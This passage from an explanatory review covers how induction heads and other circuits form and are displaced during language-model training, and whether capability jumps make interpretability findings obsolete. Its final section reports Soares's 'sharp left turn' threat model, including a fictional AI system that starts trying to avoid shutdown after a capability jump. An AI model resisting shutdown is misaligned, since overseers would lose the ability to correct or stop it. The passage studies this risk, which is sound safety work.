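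In MultiBERTs, a family of language models that fill in missing words, the probe's accuracy on random vectors rose early in training and then fell to chance. Anand and colleagues report the same pattern in Pythia 1.4B. The benefit of context also declined for ordinary words, but much more slowly, as the models memorised more about each word. In small models trained on artificial sentences, resetting the token vectors every 1,000 steps preserved the ability to handle unfamiliar vectors.

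These tests measure knowledge of parts of speech, so they don't show that induction heads stopped working. As training shapes the vectors of real tokens, random vectors may also become less like the ones the model normally processes, which could itself make the probe fail. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that induction works for any A and B. It may work for new combinations of familiar tokens but fail for tokens that were rare or absent in training. Anand and colleagues cite otherwise capable models that cannot repeat such a token when asked.

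There is no comparable evidence that language models lose induction in general. The in-context learning score stayed near 0.4 nats in Olsson and colleagues' models, and the abilities that Tigges tracked rarely declined. Xu's ablations imply a fall in accuracy that may be an exception, but it comes from a single artificial test. Copying also remains useful in language modelling because new texts keep introducing names and phrases that a model could not have memorised, whereas models in the fixed-label experiments could eventually answer every training example from memory.

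### Addresses, roles and algorithms

Which head performs which role is the finding most likely to become outdated. "L7H15 is an induction head" was true of OLMoE at 20 billion tokens and false at 5 trillion, so researchers need to name the checkpoint when they make such a claim. Updating the claim is fairly easy if they already have a test for the role, because they can rerun it. Finding heads that support induction but don't pass the test takes more work, because it requires ablation.

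The roles in the circuit last longer than the particular heads that fill them. A list of roles can still be incomplete, as OLMoE's duplicate-token heads show. Individual heads can also change roles. For example, some induction heads later become function-vector heads, which the next section covers.

In the language models studied so far, the algorithm has lasted longer than the particular heads that carry it out, although the most direct evidence comes from one task. In the 2025 experiment with images and labels, the second-layer heads stayed the same while the algorithm changed. The test with swapped labels revealed the change because the old and new algorithms give different answers to it, whereas checking those heads' weights would have missed it.

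## How much of in-context learning does the circuit explain?

Olsson and colleagues proposed two hypotheses about how much of in-context learning depends on induction heads. The weak hypothesis is that induction heads contribute to it in transformers of every size. The strong hypothesis, which they presented as tentative, is that induction heads perform most of it, even in large models.

The strong hypothesis covers approximate matching, such as the translation head's, as well as literal copying. For two-layer attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues could argue by elimination, because the only other candidates were simple copying heads, which one-layer models also have without gaining much from context. This argument doesn't extend to models with hundreds of heads. They also noted that their case was stronger for the phase change than for the end of training.

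### Removing induction heads from larger models

The 2022 ablations covered only models with up to six layers. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) ablated induction heads in Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). Crosbie and Shutova took the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced their outputs with average outputs on unrelated text. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers.

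They measured few-shot accuracy. In one task, each example is a string of four letters, labelled "Foo" if it repeats a pair (X H X H) and "Bar" if it is random. In another, "Foo" and "Bar" stand for pairs of categories, such as a fruit with an animal or a piece of furniture with a profession. The examples with the same categories as the question never shared a word with it, so exact matching on those words couldn't solve the task. These are the accuracies with ten examples, where guessing would give 50%:

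| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed | Top 3% kept, matching blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 79.7% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 69.4% | 98.3% | 82.2% |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.5% | 84.1% | 61.2% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 89.1% | 96.3% | 83.3% |

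On the letter task, removing about ten heads eliminated three quarters of Llama-3-8B's advantage over guessing. The last column comes from an experiment that kept the heads but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens. Crosbie and Shutova take the resulting drop as evidence that the heads work by induction. But each label follows a colon, so the block also kept the final colon from attending to the earlier labels. A head could use those labels for another purpose, such as identifying the task.

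Ordinary language tasks gave similar results. When Llama-3-8B had to judge whether sentences were subjective, removing the top 1% of induction heads eliminated 64% of the benefit of seeing ten examples, while removing random heads eliminated 12%. Hate-speech detection was an exception, with no clear difference between removing induction heads and removing random ones. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores substantially reduced the performance of SpiritLM, a model of speech and text. Removing a group of heads that don't match prefixes slightly improved it.

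### Function-vector heads

In a prompt such as "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", the answer "slow" doesn't appear, so the model can't copy it and has to infer from the examples that the task is to give opposites. A function vector is a compact representation of such a task inside the model. When researchers extract this vector and add it to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples, the model often still performs the task. Function-vector heads are the attention heads whose outputs carry this representation.

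Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head in three steps:

1. Average the head's output over many prompts for the same task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
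3. Set the head's output to the average from step 1 and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.

If the right answer has a probability of 4% after shuffling and 10% with the head's output restored, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt.

In seven of the 12 models, none of the top 2% of function-vector heads were also among the top 2% of induction heads. In the other five, the overlap was between 5% and 15%. The two scores are still correlated: a typical function-vector head ranks at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing the top 10% of induction heads will therefore also remove many function-vector heads.

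Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to choose the function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy the most, followed by removing induction heads and then random heads. They then repeated the experiment, this time leaving the top 2% of the other type in place. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably, but removing induction heads now had little effect. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads had about as little effect as removing random heads.

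The difference grew with size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two types mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot answers, and chose induction heads for where they attend in random text, so it isn't surprising that function-vector heads matter more for few-shot answers. Using separate tasks to select and test the heads reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Protecting the top function-vector heads while removing induction heads also keeps any head that belongs to both groups, even if it uses induction to build its representation of the task.

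*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which complete patterns of abstract variables instead of particular tokens, and proposes that their outputs can be thought of as function vectors. Function-vector heads might then use an algorithm similar to induction. But by the 2022 definition, a head counts as an induction head only if it also copies repeated random tokens.

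### Copying tokens and copying concepts

To translate a word, a model has to know both the task and which word to translate. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* studies how four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters retrieve the word. It transplants each head's output into another text and ranks the heads by two scores. The token-copying score is how much the transplant raises the probability of the next random token. The concept-copying score is how much it raises the probability of the *second* token of a name or word, such as "ax" in "waxwing" (split into "w", "ax" and "wing"). Heads with high concept-copying scores seem to carry whole words.

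The two rankings had little overlap at the top. Token heads attend to the next token to be copied, as induction heads do, while concept heads attend to the end of the next word. The researchers then removed the top heads from each ranking and gave the models lists of ten words to copy or transform, with 1,024 prompts per task. In Llama-2-7B, the results separated clearly:

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
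|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy drops |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |

The model can still copy English words after either removal because it has two ways to copy them. With 32 token heads removed, about 3% of all its heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it would normally have copied exactly. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension, a shorter way to write the same operation. Removing token heads had less clear effects in Pythia-6.9B.

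Concept heads and function-vector heads play different roles in translation. When the outputs of 80 concept heads were transplanted from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one, Llama-2-7B tended to give the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Transplanting the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the output language but kept the meaning. The two types aren't fully separate, though, since in each of the two Llama models a single head had the highest score for both.

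These results weaken one of the arguments for the strong hypothesis. Olsson and colleagues had found a head that passed the random-token test and also helped with translation, which made it plausible that induction heads generally perform tasks like translation. In the Llama models, the heads that matter most for translation are mostly not the ones that copy random tokens.

### Are induction heads needed to learn few-shot tasks?

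Induction heads may matter earlier in training even if few-shot learning in the finished model depends little on them. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints of each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 (2 billion tokens) and function-vector heads around step 16,000 (34 billion tokens). Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising afterwards.

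Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. None of the final induction heads had started out as function-vector heads. This also complicates Xu's finding that former induction heads in Pythia 1B had become attention sinks. Xu's texts contained random tokens and no few-shot task, so a function-vector head might have been inactive on them and looked like a sink.

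Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations:

- Induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, and the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one.
- Function-vector heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall because they attend to a wider range of things.

They prefer the first explanation, because function-vector heads with low induction scores still matter a lot for few-shot accuracy. But it doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. They suggest suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

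Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did something close to this. They trained two models with a billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one of them, they left out of the loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair. That excluded 31.7% of the tokens, so this model had much less to gain from learning to copy. They then tested both on 34 few-shot tasks that call for generating an answer, such as naming a country's capital:

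| | Ordinary training | Copyable tokens left out |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.8 | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Few-shot accuracy | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Few-shot accuracy, no example shares the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The second model was 66% less accurate at repeating random tokens, and its loss showed no phase change. It still learned the few-shot tasks at about the same time as the first model, and function-vector heads still developed. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying, at least for the first 5,000 steps, so the choice of tokens caused the difference.

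Averaging across tasks obscures a large drop on three tasks that involve whole sentences, where accuracy fell from 39.2% to 9.4%. On the other 31 tasks, it rose slightly, from an average of 18.8% to 20.4%. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples and a model can do well by copying it. When Şahin and colleagues removed the examples that contained the right answer, the ordinary model's accuracy on the sentence tasks fell to 4.7%.

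The experiment shows that a model doesn't need the usual phase change to learn few-shot tasks, but induction may still be necessary, because the second model kept some ability to copy and one strong prefix-matching head. Both models were also weak on many tasks. The main comparison used one random seed, though more runs and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

### Why the studies disagree

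Much of the conflict between the 2022 study and Yin and Steinhardt's comes from using "in-context learning" in two senses. When Yin and Steinhardt measured the in-context learning score instead of few-shot accuracy, the ranking of the two kinds of head reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the score more than removing function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed as models got larger. In the smallest models, removing either kind affected the score little more than removing random heads.

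The score can also hide damage, because it is a difference between two losses. Suppose removing function-vector heads raises the loss by 0.30 nats at the 50th token and 0.32 at the 500th, while removing induction heads raises it by 0.05 and 0.20. Removing function-vector heads does more harm at both positions but lowers the score by only 0.02 nats, compared with 0.15 for induction heads.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* found that, in a conventionally trained model with 3 billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered the in-context learning score more, but removing function-vector heads harmed the predictions more, even late in the text. It used the same kind of protected ablation as Yin and Steinhardt and confirmed that function-vector heads matter more for few-shot tasks.

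Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the score using only tokens that the model could not have predicted by copying, and even the ordinary model's score didn't jump. The sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues observed may therefore have been mostly in copying.

The two senses of in-context learning can't explain why Crosbie and Shutova reached a different conclusion from Yin and Steinhardt, since both studies measured few-shot accuracy. Overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads could explain it. Yin and Steinhardt also found that removing induction heads did more harm than removing random ones, until they protected function-vector heads from removal. Crosbie and Shutova didn't protect those heads.

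The tasks also differ. The labels "Foo" and "Bar" appear in the prompt, so a head can answer by copying the right one, but many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require an answer that isn't in the prompt. Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating Crosbie and Shutova's tasks in Llama-3-8B with the function-vector heads protected from ablation.

The method used to disable a head seems to matter less. Yin and Steinhardt got similar results whether they replaced its output with an average, with zeros or with another head's output. A large effect from removing a head also doesn't show that the head is responsible for most of the behavior. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from each of eight small models and measured how well the models completed copied text. In Pythia-70M, removing the head lowered the copying score by 1.41, while removing the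 MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. An MLP is much larger than one head, and removing it can disrupt the whole model, so the comparison doesn't show that the MLP performs the copying.

The share of in-context learning that comes from induction heads also varies between models of similar size, so no single percentage applies to all transformers. The study of depth growth also tested a depth-grown model and a model that passes its input through the same block of layers twice. Both relied more on induction heads than the conventional model did, for few-shot tasks as well as for predicting later tokens.

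### Where the two hypotheses stand

The weak hypothesis has held up well. Induction heads help small and large models copy from their context, and copying makes later text easier to predict.

The evidence is against the strong hypothesis for few-shot learning, at least in the models of up to 7 billion parameters that Yin and Steinhardt tested. The hypothesis remains unproven in large models for in-context learning in the broad sense that Olsson and colleagues defined. Induction heads affect the score more than function-vector heads do, but they may not account for most of it, because other components may also contribute.

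Yin and Steinhardt give scale as one reason earlier work reached a different conclusion, and they describe the 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues as covering models with one to three layers. That study tracked models with up to 13 billion parameters, but it ablated only the small ones. Scale does matter, since function-vector heads become more important for few-shot tasks in larger models. But the main problem is that the strong hypothesis was always broader than its evidence. Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence that induction heads accounted for most in-context learning in large models, and they didn't measure few-shot accuracy after removing heads from a model of any size. They stated these limits fairly clearly.

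None of this undermines the explanation of how an induction head matches and copies, but that explanation doesn't account for in-context learning in general. A developer who tracked only the prefix-matching and in-context learning scores of Şahin and colleagues' second model would have seen no phase change, and could easily have missed that the model was learning few-shot tasks.

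## What happens to earlier mechanisms when a new circuit forms?

If a researcher studied a model just before the phase change, some findings would soon become false, and others would stay true but explain less of what the model does.

### What a researcher could find beforehand

Hoogland and colleagues trained a small language model that began by learning bigram statistics, or which token tends to follow which. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), another version of their paper, dates this to the first 900 training steps. Between steps 900 and 6,500, the model learned common sequences of three or more tokens and began to depend on positional information. Some first-layer heads also attended more to the previous token. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) uses the same stages and reports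 that previous-token heads developed next, followed by induction heads.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar start in Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The models' predictions quickly came close to single-token and bigram frequencies, and the loss approached the lowest value possible with those statistics.

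Shortly before the phase change, a researcher could therefore have reported that:

- Token frequencies and bigrams account for most of the model's predictions.
- Particular weights store the bigram statistics.
- Some heads attend to the previous token.
- Text beyond the first 50 tokens or so barely improves the predictions.

The last finding stops being true after the phase change, because later context starts to help. The finding about previous-token heads stays true, but those heads gain a new use. A careful researcher might have seen this coming, though few people would have known what to look for. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began writing to and reading from a shared part of the residual stream before the outputs or attention patterns changed measurably.

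### Addition, reuse, override and replacement

A new circuit can affect an older mechanism in at least four ways:

- Addition: the old mechanism works as before, and the new circuit makes a separate contribution.
- Reuse: the new circuit takes an old component's output as its input.
- Override: the old mechanism makes the same contribution, but the new circuit outweighs it.
- Replacement: training dismantles the old mechanism or gives its components another job.

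More than one of these can apply to the same mechanism. Suppose a model's bigram statistics make the logit of "Smith" after "Mr" 3 higher than the logit of "D", so "Smith" is about 20 times as likely. After the phase change, an induction head adds 4 to the logit of "D" whenever "Mr D" has appeared earlier in the text. "D" is now about 2.7 times as likely as "Smith", although the bigram mechanism hasn't changed. When "Mr" appears for the first time in a text, the induction head adds nothing, and "Smith" is still about 20 times as likely as "D".

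The researcher's description of the bigram mechanism is still accurate in this example, but it is no longer enough to predict the output when text repeats. Anyone using it has to check first whether an induction head is active.

### Bigrams in trained models

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the bigram mechanism in trained models by searching each model for a small set of weights that predicts the next token from the current one alone when all the other weights are set to zero. They left the embedding and normalisation weights in place. To find this set, they scaled each weight by a number between 0 and 1 and trained only those numbers. The training rewarded predictions that matched bigram statistics and penalised keeping many weights. By the end, nearly all the numbers were close to 0 or 1, so nearly every weight was clearly in the set or out of it.

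They then compared the loss on each token with the loss that pure bigram statistics would give. The table shows the correlations for the whole model and for the best set of weights:

| Model | Whole model | Selected weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.737 | 0.961 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.650 | 0.983 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 |

About 10 million weights were enough to closely reproduce bigram predictions at any model size. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings gave a correlation of 0.959 with those predictions. The larger models contain a near-perfect bigram predictor, yet their actual predictions are further from bigram predictions than those of the smaller models. This is what we would expect if new circuits were added alongside the bigram predictor and overrode its output.

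The timing also suggests that the phase change didn't destroy the mechanism. In Pythia 1B, the selected weights matched bigrams best at around step 4,000, or about 8 billion tokens. By then, most of the model's induction heads had formed, and more than 2,000 steps had passed since the whole model came closest to bigram predictions. The model seems to have kept improving its bigram statistics while relying on them less. The mechanism later became somewhat less compact, with the estimated correlation for 500,000 weights falling from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at step 143,000. Chang and Bergen suggest that training may have partly repurposed those weights for subtler predictions, which would be a mild form of replacement.

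The search also found bigram predictors in randomly initialised models, though less accurate ones, so finding one in a trained model does not by itself show that the model uses it. Ablation gives better evidence. Removing the selected weights from a trained model left it repeating a single frequent token, while removing a random set of the same size from the same parts of the model had almost no effect. This shows that the weights are essential, but they could be doing something more general than storing bigrams.

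Chang and Bergen ran a separate search at each checkpoint. In every case, the first MLP contained more of the selected weights than any other part of the model, so a finding about the mechanism's rough location would have held up across checkpoints. These results alone don't show that a list of individual weights would have held up too.

### Following features across checkpoints

Researchers can also track what a model represents. A sparse autoencoder trained on one checkpoint produces a list of features, but one trained on the next checkpoint produces a different list, and matching the two is difficult. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one list for all the checkpoints at once. It takes a token x in some text, combines the model's activity at every checkpoint into a single set of feature strengths fᵢ(x), and uses these to reconstruct the activity at each checkpoint c:

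activity at c ≈ b꜀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ꜀

The strength fᵢ(x) is the same for all checkpoints, but the direction dᵢ꜀ can differ, and b꜀ is a constant for each checkpoint. The length of dᵢ꜀ indicates how strongly feature i is present at checkpoint c. If its lengths at four successive checkpoints are 0, 0.1, 1 and 0.9, the feature mostly formed between the second and third. If the angle of dᵢ꜀ changes, the feature has rotated, so a probe trained to read it at an early checkpoint may fail at a later one.

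Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of each Pythia model, using activity from a middle layer. Most features belonged to one of two groups. One group was present in the random starting weights, briefly dipped and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. The other began to form around step 1,000, close to when Pythia's induction heads appear. Both groups also appeared in two Pythia models with other random seeds and, with small differences, in a version of GPT-2.

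Most of the new features lasted, with directions longer than a set threshold at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Even a feature that formed at step 1,000 and never faded would reach only 66%, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before that step. The fading features mostly represented individual tokens. A researcher who catalogued a middle layer at step 512 would have described many features that were fading and missed most of those that mattered later.

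Ge and colleagues also report that feature directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles. The calculation covers features that formed during training, most of which had barely begun to form before step 1,000. A feature that is almost absent has no well-defined direction, so the result doesn't show that established features rotated or that all earlier probes and steering vectors became useless. After step 1,000, features turned more slowly and kept a noticeable similarity to their early directions until the end of training.

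In the larger model, features for the previous token formed at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Most induction features formed only between steps 10,000 and 100,000, much later than induction heads usually appear. An induction feature had to activate on the second A in a text like A B … A B but not on the first. The dates needn't conflict, because a head can copy tokens before the middle layer has a separate feature of this kind.

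### How many features vanish?

Ge and colleagues give no overall percentages for features that vanish or appear, and such figures would depend heavily on the method. In the 160-million-parameter model, they found three features that all activate on long repeated passages, each present during a different period of training. The concept itself persisted, perhaps with small changes in when it activated, even though the sequence looks like one mechanism replacing another twice. Larger crosscoders divided the same concept into more such features, but nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000 still had exactly one of them active.

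In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) give percentages for a different part of the model. They applied a crosscoder to the readout, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. In Pythia 1B, 24% of the readout's features peaked early and then decayed, but the figure fell to 0.02% when they left out the checkpoints before step 256. Nearly all the features persisted in Pythia 6.9B, while most features in OLMo-2-7B emerged late. There is therefore no general figure for the share of a model's features that survives, and a figure that includes the random starting weights is weak evidence about the phase change.

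Three checkpoints give a closer view of the period around it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared Pythia 1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. Xu's measurements of the same model put the formation of its first strong induction heads between 1 and 2 billion tokens. Bayazit and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "keys", and estimated how much removing each feature would affect the choice of verb. They then divided the effect at each checkpoint by the feature's total over all three, so each row below adds up to 1 apart from rounding:

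| What the feature detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", as a word or a fragment | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model moved from detecting particular tokens to detecting grammatical classes. Features that mattered at 1 billion tokens often still mattered at 4 billion, but many of the most important ones at 4 billion were new. The "man" feature had almost no effect at 4 billion tokens but regained its importance by the end of training, so a single later check can be misleading. The mechanism also kept changing after accuracy had levelled off, as new features continued to appear.

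These effects are estimated from gradients, people assigned the labels by reading examples, and the task isn't induction. The study shows how well an earlier explanation of grammar holds across the phase change, but not whether induction heads caused any of the differences.

### A changing readout

A description of the residual stream can stay accurate while its effect on the output changes. If h is the final residual stream and w is the readout's vector for some token, that token's logit is h · w. Between two checkpoints it changes by

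Δ(h · w) = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

so the logit can change even if h stays the same. He and colleagues give an example from Pythia 1B at step 1,000. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model's own readout favours "is". The finished model's readout, applied to the same residual stream, favours "are". Over a set of simple agreement sentences, this swap raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. The gain depends on how the final readout is oriented, however. When they rotated that readout to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%.

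In Pythia, the readout changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, or about 1 to 3.4 billion tokens. This period overlaps with when induction heads formed, so a sudden change in outputs then may come partly from the readout. Changes in the readout can't explain the whole phase change, because the prefix-matching score doesn't pass through the readout, and the one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues had a readout but no phase change. If a researcher interprets early activity by passing it through the readout, some of those interpretations will probably become outdated as the readout changes.

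### Three circuits in succession

The clearest case of new circuits displacing old ones comes from a toy model. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two single-head attention layers followed by an MLP. The items came from 64 classes, and each of three tasks assigned labels to them differently. The model was given four items with their labels under one task and had to label a fifth item that wasn't among them, so it couldn't copy that item's label from the examples. It had to store the item's label under each task and infer from the examples which task applied.

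It learned this in three phases:

| Phase | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | The final item attends to itself | The final item attends to itself |
| 2 | About 75% | The final item attends to the example labels | The final item attends to itself |
| 3 | 100% | Each label attends to its item | The final item attends to the example labels |

In phase 1, the model doesn't use the examples and picks among the three labels it has memorized for the item, so it is right about a third of the time. In phase 2, it uses the labels in the examples but not the information about which item each label belongs to.

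To explain why that helps, Minegishi and colleagues analysed a simpler version with two tasks, in which no two items share a label under the same task. Say an item has label 5 under one task and label 9 under the other. If 9 appears next to a different item, it can't be the answer, so the answer must be 5. With K items and four examples, the chance of seeing the wrong label is 4/(K − 1). If the model guesses in all other cases, its expected accuracy is

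1/2 + 2/(K − 1)

This gives 79% for 8 items, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. Models restricted to the phase 2 attention pattern closely matched these figures.

In phase 3, the first layer links each label to its item, much as a previous-token head does in an induction circuit. The second layer then combines these pairs to identify the task, whereas an induction head would copy one label.

This is some evidence for the obsolescence claim. An accurate description of the first layer in phase 1 would have been wrong in phase 2, and a corrected description would have been wrong in phase 3. The earlier circuits also don't seem to be necessary. When the items within each class varied enough, the model skipped both and formed the final circuit directly.

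But the later circuits still use some of what the model learned in phase 1. The final item's label never appears next to it in the examples, so the model needs its remembered labels in all three phases. Minegishi and colleagues tracked attention and not where the model stores those labels. The storage could therefore have changed, but the model would still remember several labels per item.

The architecture also made displacement likely. Attention weights add up to one, so a layer with a single head can't fully attend to two things at once. When Minegishi and colleagues gave each layer two heads, one head kept a pattern like that of phase 1 while the other developed the final circuit. Accuracy then rose more smoothly, although the second head still passed through the phase 2 pattern. Old and new circuits can therefore coexist if there are enough heads for both, and a language model can have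 hundreds. But a circuit still changed during the smoother rise, so an earlier description may no longer hold even if accuracy never jumped.

They also examined GPT2-XL, a trained 48-layer language model, on prompts with two labelled film reviews. Attention from labels to their reviews was strongest in the early layers, and attention to the labels was stronger in later layers, as in phase 3. The measurements average over all the heads in a layer, so they can't show whether older circuits survive alongside the new one.

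### A direct test for induction heads

None of these studies takes a detailed account of a model from just before the phase change and tests it on the same model afterwards. Olsson and colleagues came closest with an ablation experiment, in which removing induction heads moved the predictions back towards where they had been before the phase change. This suggests that much of the old behaviour was still available, but the experiment measured only the direction of the change, not how completely the old predictions returned.

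A two-layer attention-only model would be a good place to start, because it is cheap to train and researchers can read much of it directly from the weights. They would save a checkpoint just before induction heads form and write down what each component does, including the bigram statistics in the path that bypasses the attention heads. They would also record specific predictions, such as how much removing a given head raises the loss on particular tokens. After the phase change, they would test those predictions without revising them, separately for texts with and without repetition:

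| Relation to the old mechanism | Expected result after the phase change |
|---|---|
| Addition | The old component writes the same output, and the predictions hold where nothing repeats |
| Reuse | Removing the old component now also harms copying |
| Override | The old component writes the same output, but the model's top prediction differs where text repeats |
| Replacement | The old component writes something else, or removing it no longer has the predicted effect |

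The test needs a control, because weights keep changing during training whether or not a new circuit forms. In Pythia, the readout reorganises and the learning rate peaks at about the same time as the heads appear, so comparing two checkpoints would not separate their effects. Researchers could train a second copy from the same early checkpoint while giving no weight to the tokens most closely tied to induction, as Wang and Murfet did to keep the heads from forming. If the old account failed equally in both copies, induction heads would not be the cause.

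For models with MLPs, Chang and Bergen's method offers a simpler version of the test. Researchers could select the bigram weights before the phase change, then keep the weights at the same positions in the later model without running the search again. If those weights still predicted bigrams, the mechanism would have survived in place. If only a new search could find a bigram predictor, the function would have survived, but the earlier map would no longer show which weights perform it.

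## Must a sharp capability jump make earlier understanding obsolete?

The obsolescence claim, that a sharp gain in capability makes earlier mechanistic findings about a model useless, depends on four premises:

1. A model's capability can jump.
2. A jump reorganises the model's computation.
3. What people learned about the old computation does not apply to the new one.
4. Nobody has time to redo the work before it matters.

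If any of these premises is false, the conclusion doesn't follow. The word "must" makes the claim much stronger, because it requires premises 2 to 4 to hold for every jump. One exception would refute that claim, but would leave open whether jumps usually make earlier findings useless, or do so in the cases that matter most for safety.

### What Soares says about interpretability

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a well-known argument of this kind in two 2022 posts about what he calls the "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicts that an AI system will at some point start to generalise far beyond its training, well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering. He expects its alignment properties, the features that keep it doing what its developers want, to fail at the same time.

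He illustrates this with a fictional company that trains its systems to accept being shut down and to avoid stripmining in *Minecraft*. The training seems to work until one system makes the turn and starts trying to avoid shutdown. Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so capabilities tend to converge on something general, but that nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards those its developers intended. His main analogy is human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who invented contraception.

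This argument is about alignment properties and doesn't mention interpretability. Soares also expects some training to survive the turn. The fictional company had trained its system out of the reasoning error of convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, and he expects that lesson to generalise without trouble. If mechanisms follow the same pattern, which he doesn't claim, those that help a model predict accurately should last longer than those that restrain it. An induction circuit helps with prediction, so its survival would then tell us little about whether a safeguard would survive.

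In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares endorses interpretability research but says that it would solve the central problem only under three conditions. The tools would have to keep working on fairly difficult concepts after the AI's capabilities had jumped sharply. The AI's architecture would have to make it easy to aim the AI at a chosen concept. And the tools would have to give people enough understanding to do the aiming. He doubts all three, but he adds that better tools would help even if they fell short of solving the problem.

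He comes closest to the obsolescence claim when he discusses a plan to train a second system to report what the first one knows. He warns that the first system's concepts might quickly become uninterpretable to the second. He imagines a researcher who scans brains throughout mammalian evolution and largely decodes the visual cortex. Then humans appear, with language and abstract ideas, and the same tools are little help in understanding how people think about topology.

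In this analogy, the account of the visual cortex remains true. Humans still see, and the researcher still knows roughly how, but can't explain the new ability, which is the one that matters. The analogy therefore supports a weaker claim than obsolescence, namely that earlier findings may remain true but leave out whatever makes the system dangerous.

Premise 4 also has a basis in the posts. Soares thinks people would probably kill themselves by accident within a few years of getting general AI, so he thinks they need to master the theory before they have much experience with such systems. Analysing the induction circuit took much less time than that, but he has a far harder task in mind.

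In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, Vika, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried to make Soares's scenario more concrete by setting out its claims and proposing mechanisms for it. It also helps to set out the premises of the obsolescence claim, because induction heads bear on each one differently.

### Testing the premises on induction heads

The phase change supports premise 1, but only for a modest ability. Much of what the models gained was probably the ability to copy, and suddenly getting better at completing surnames is a much smaller gain than suddenly mastering bioengineering.

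Premise 2 is partly true here. The models began to combine information across layers in a new way, and many of their later features started to form around this time. But they kept some of what they had already learned, such as the weights that predict bigrams.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on what kind of understanding people had. Only some of the findings held up, as the previous section described, but the tools held up better. Elhage and colleagues' separation of where a head reads from what it writes follows from the architecture, which doesn't change during training, so researchers can apply it to checkpoints from before or after the phase change. They can also remove heads from either.

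Olsson and colleagues could not use these tools to reverse-engineer the heads that translate text or match categories in their largest model. The tools did work on the small attention-only models, which went through the same phase change. The tools failed on the large model because of its size and its MLPs, not because the change was sudden.

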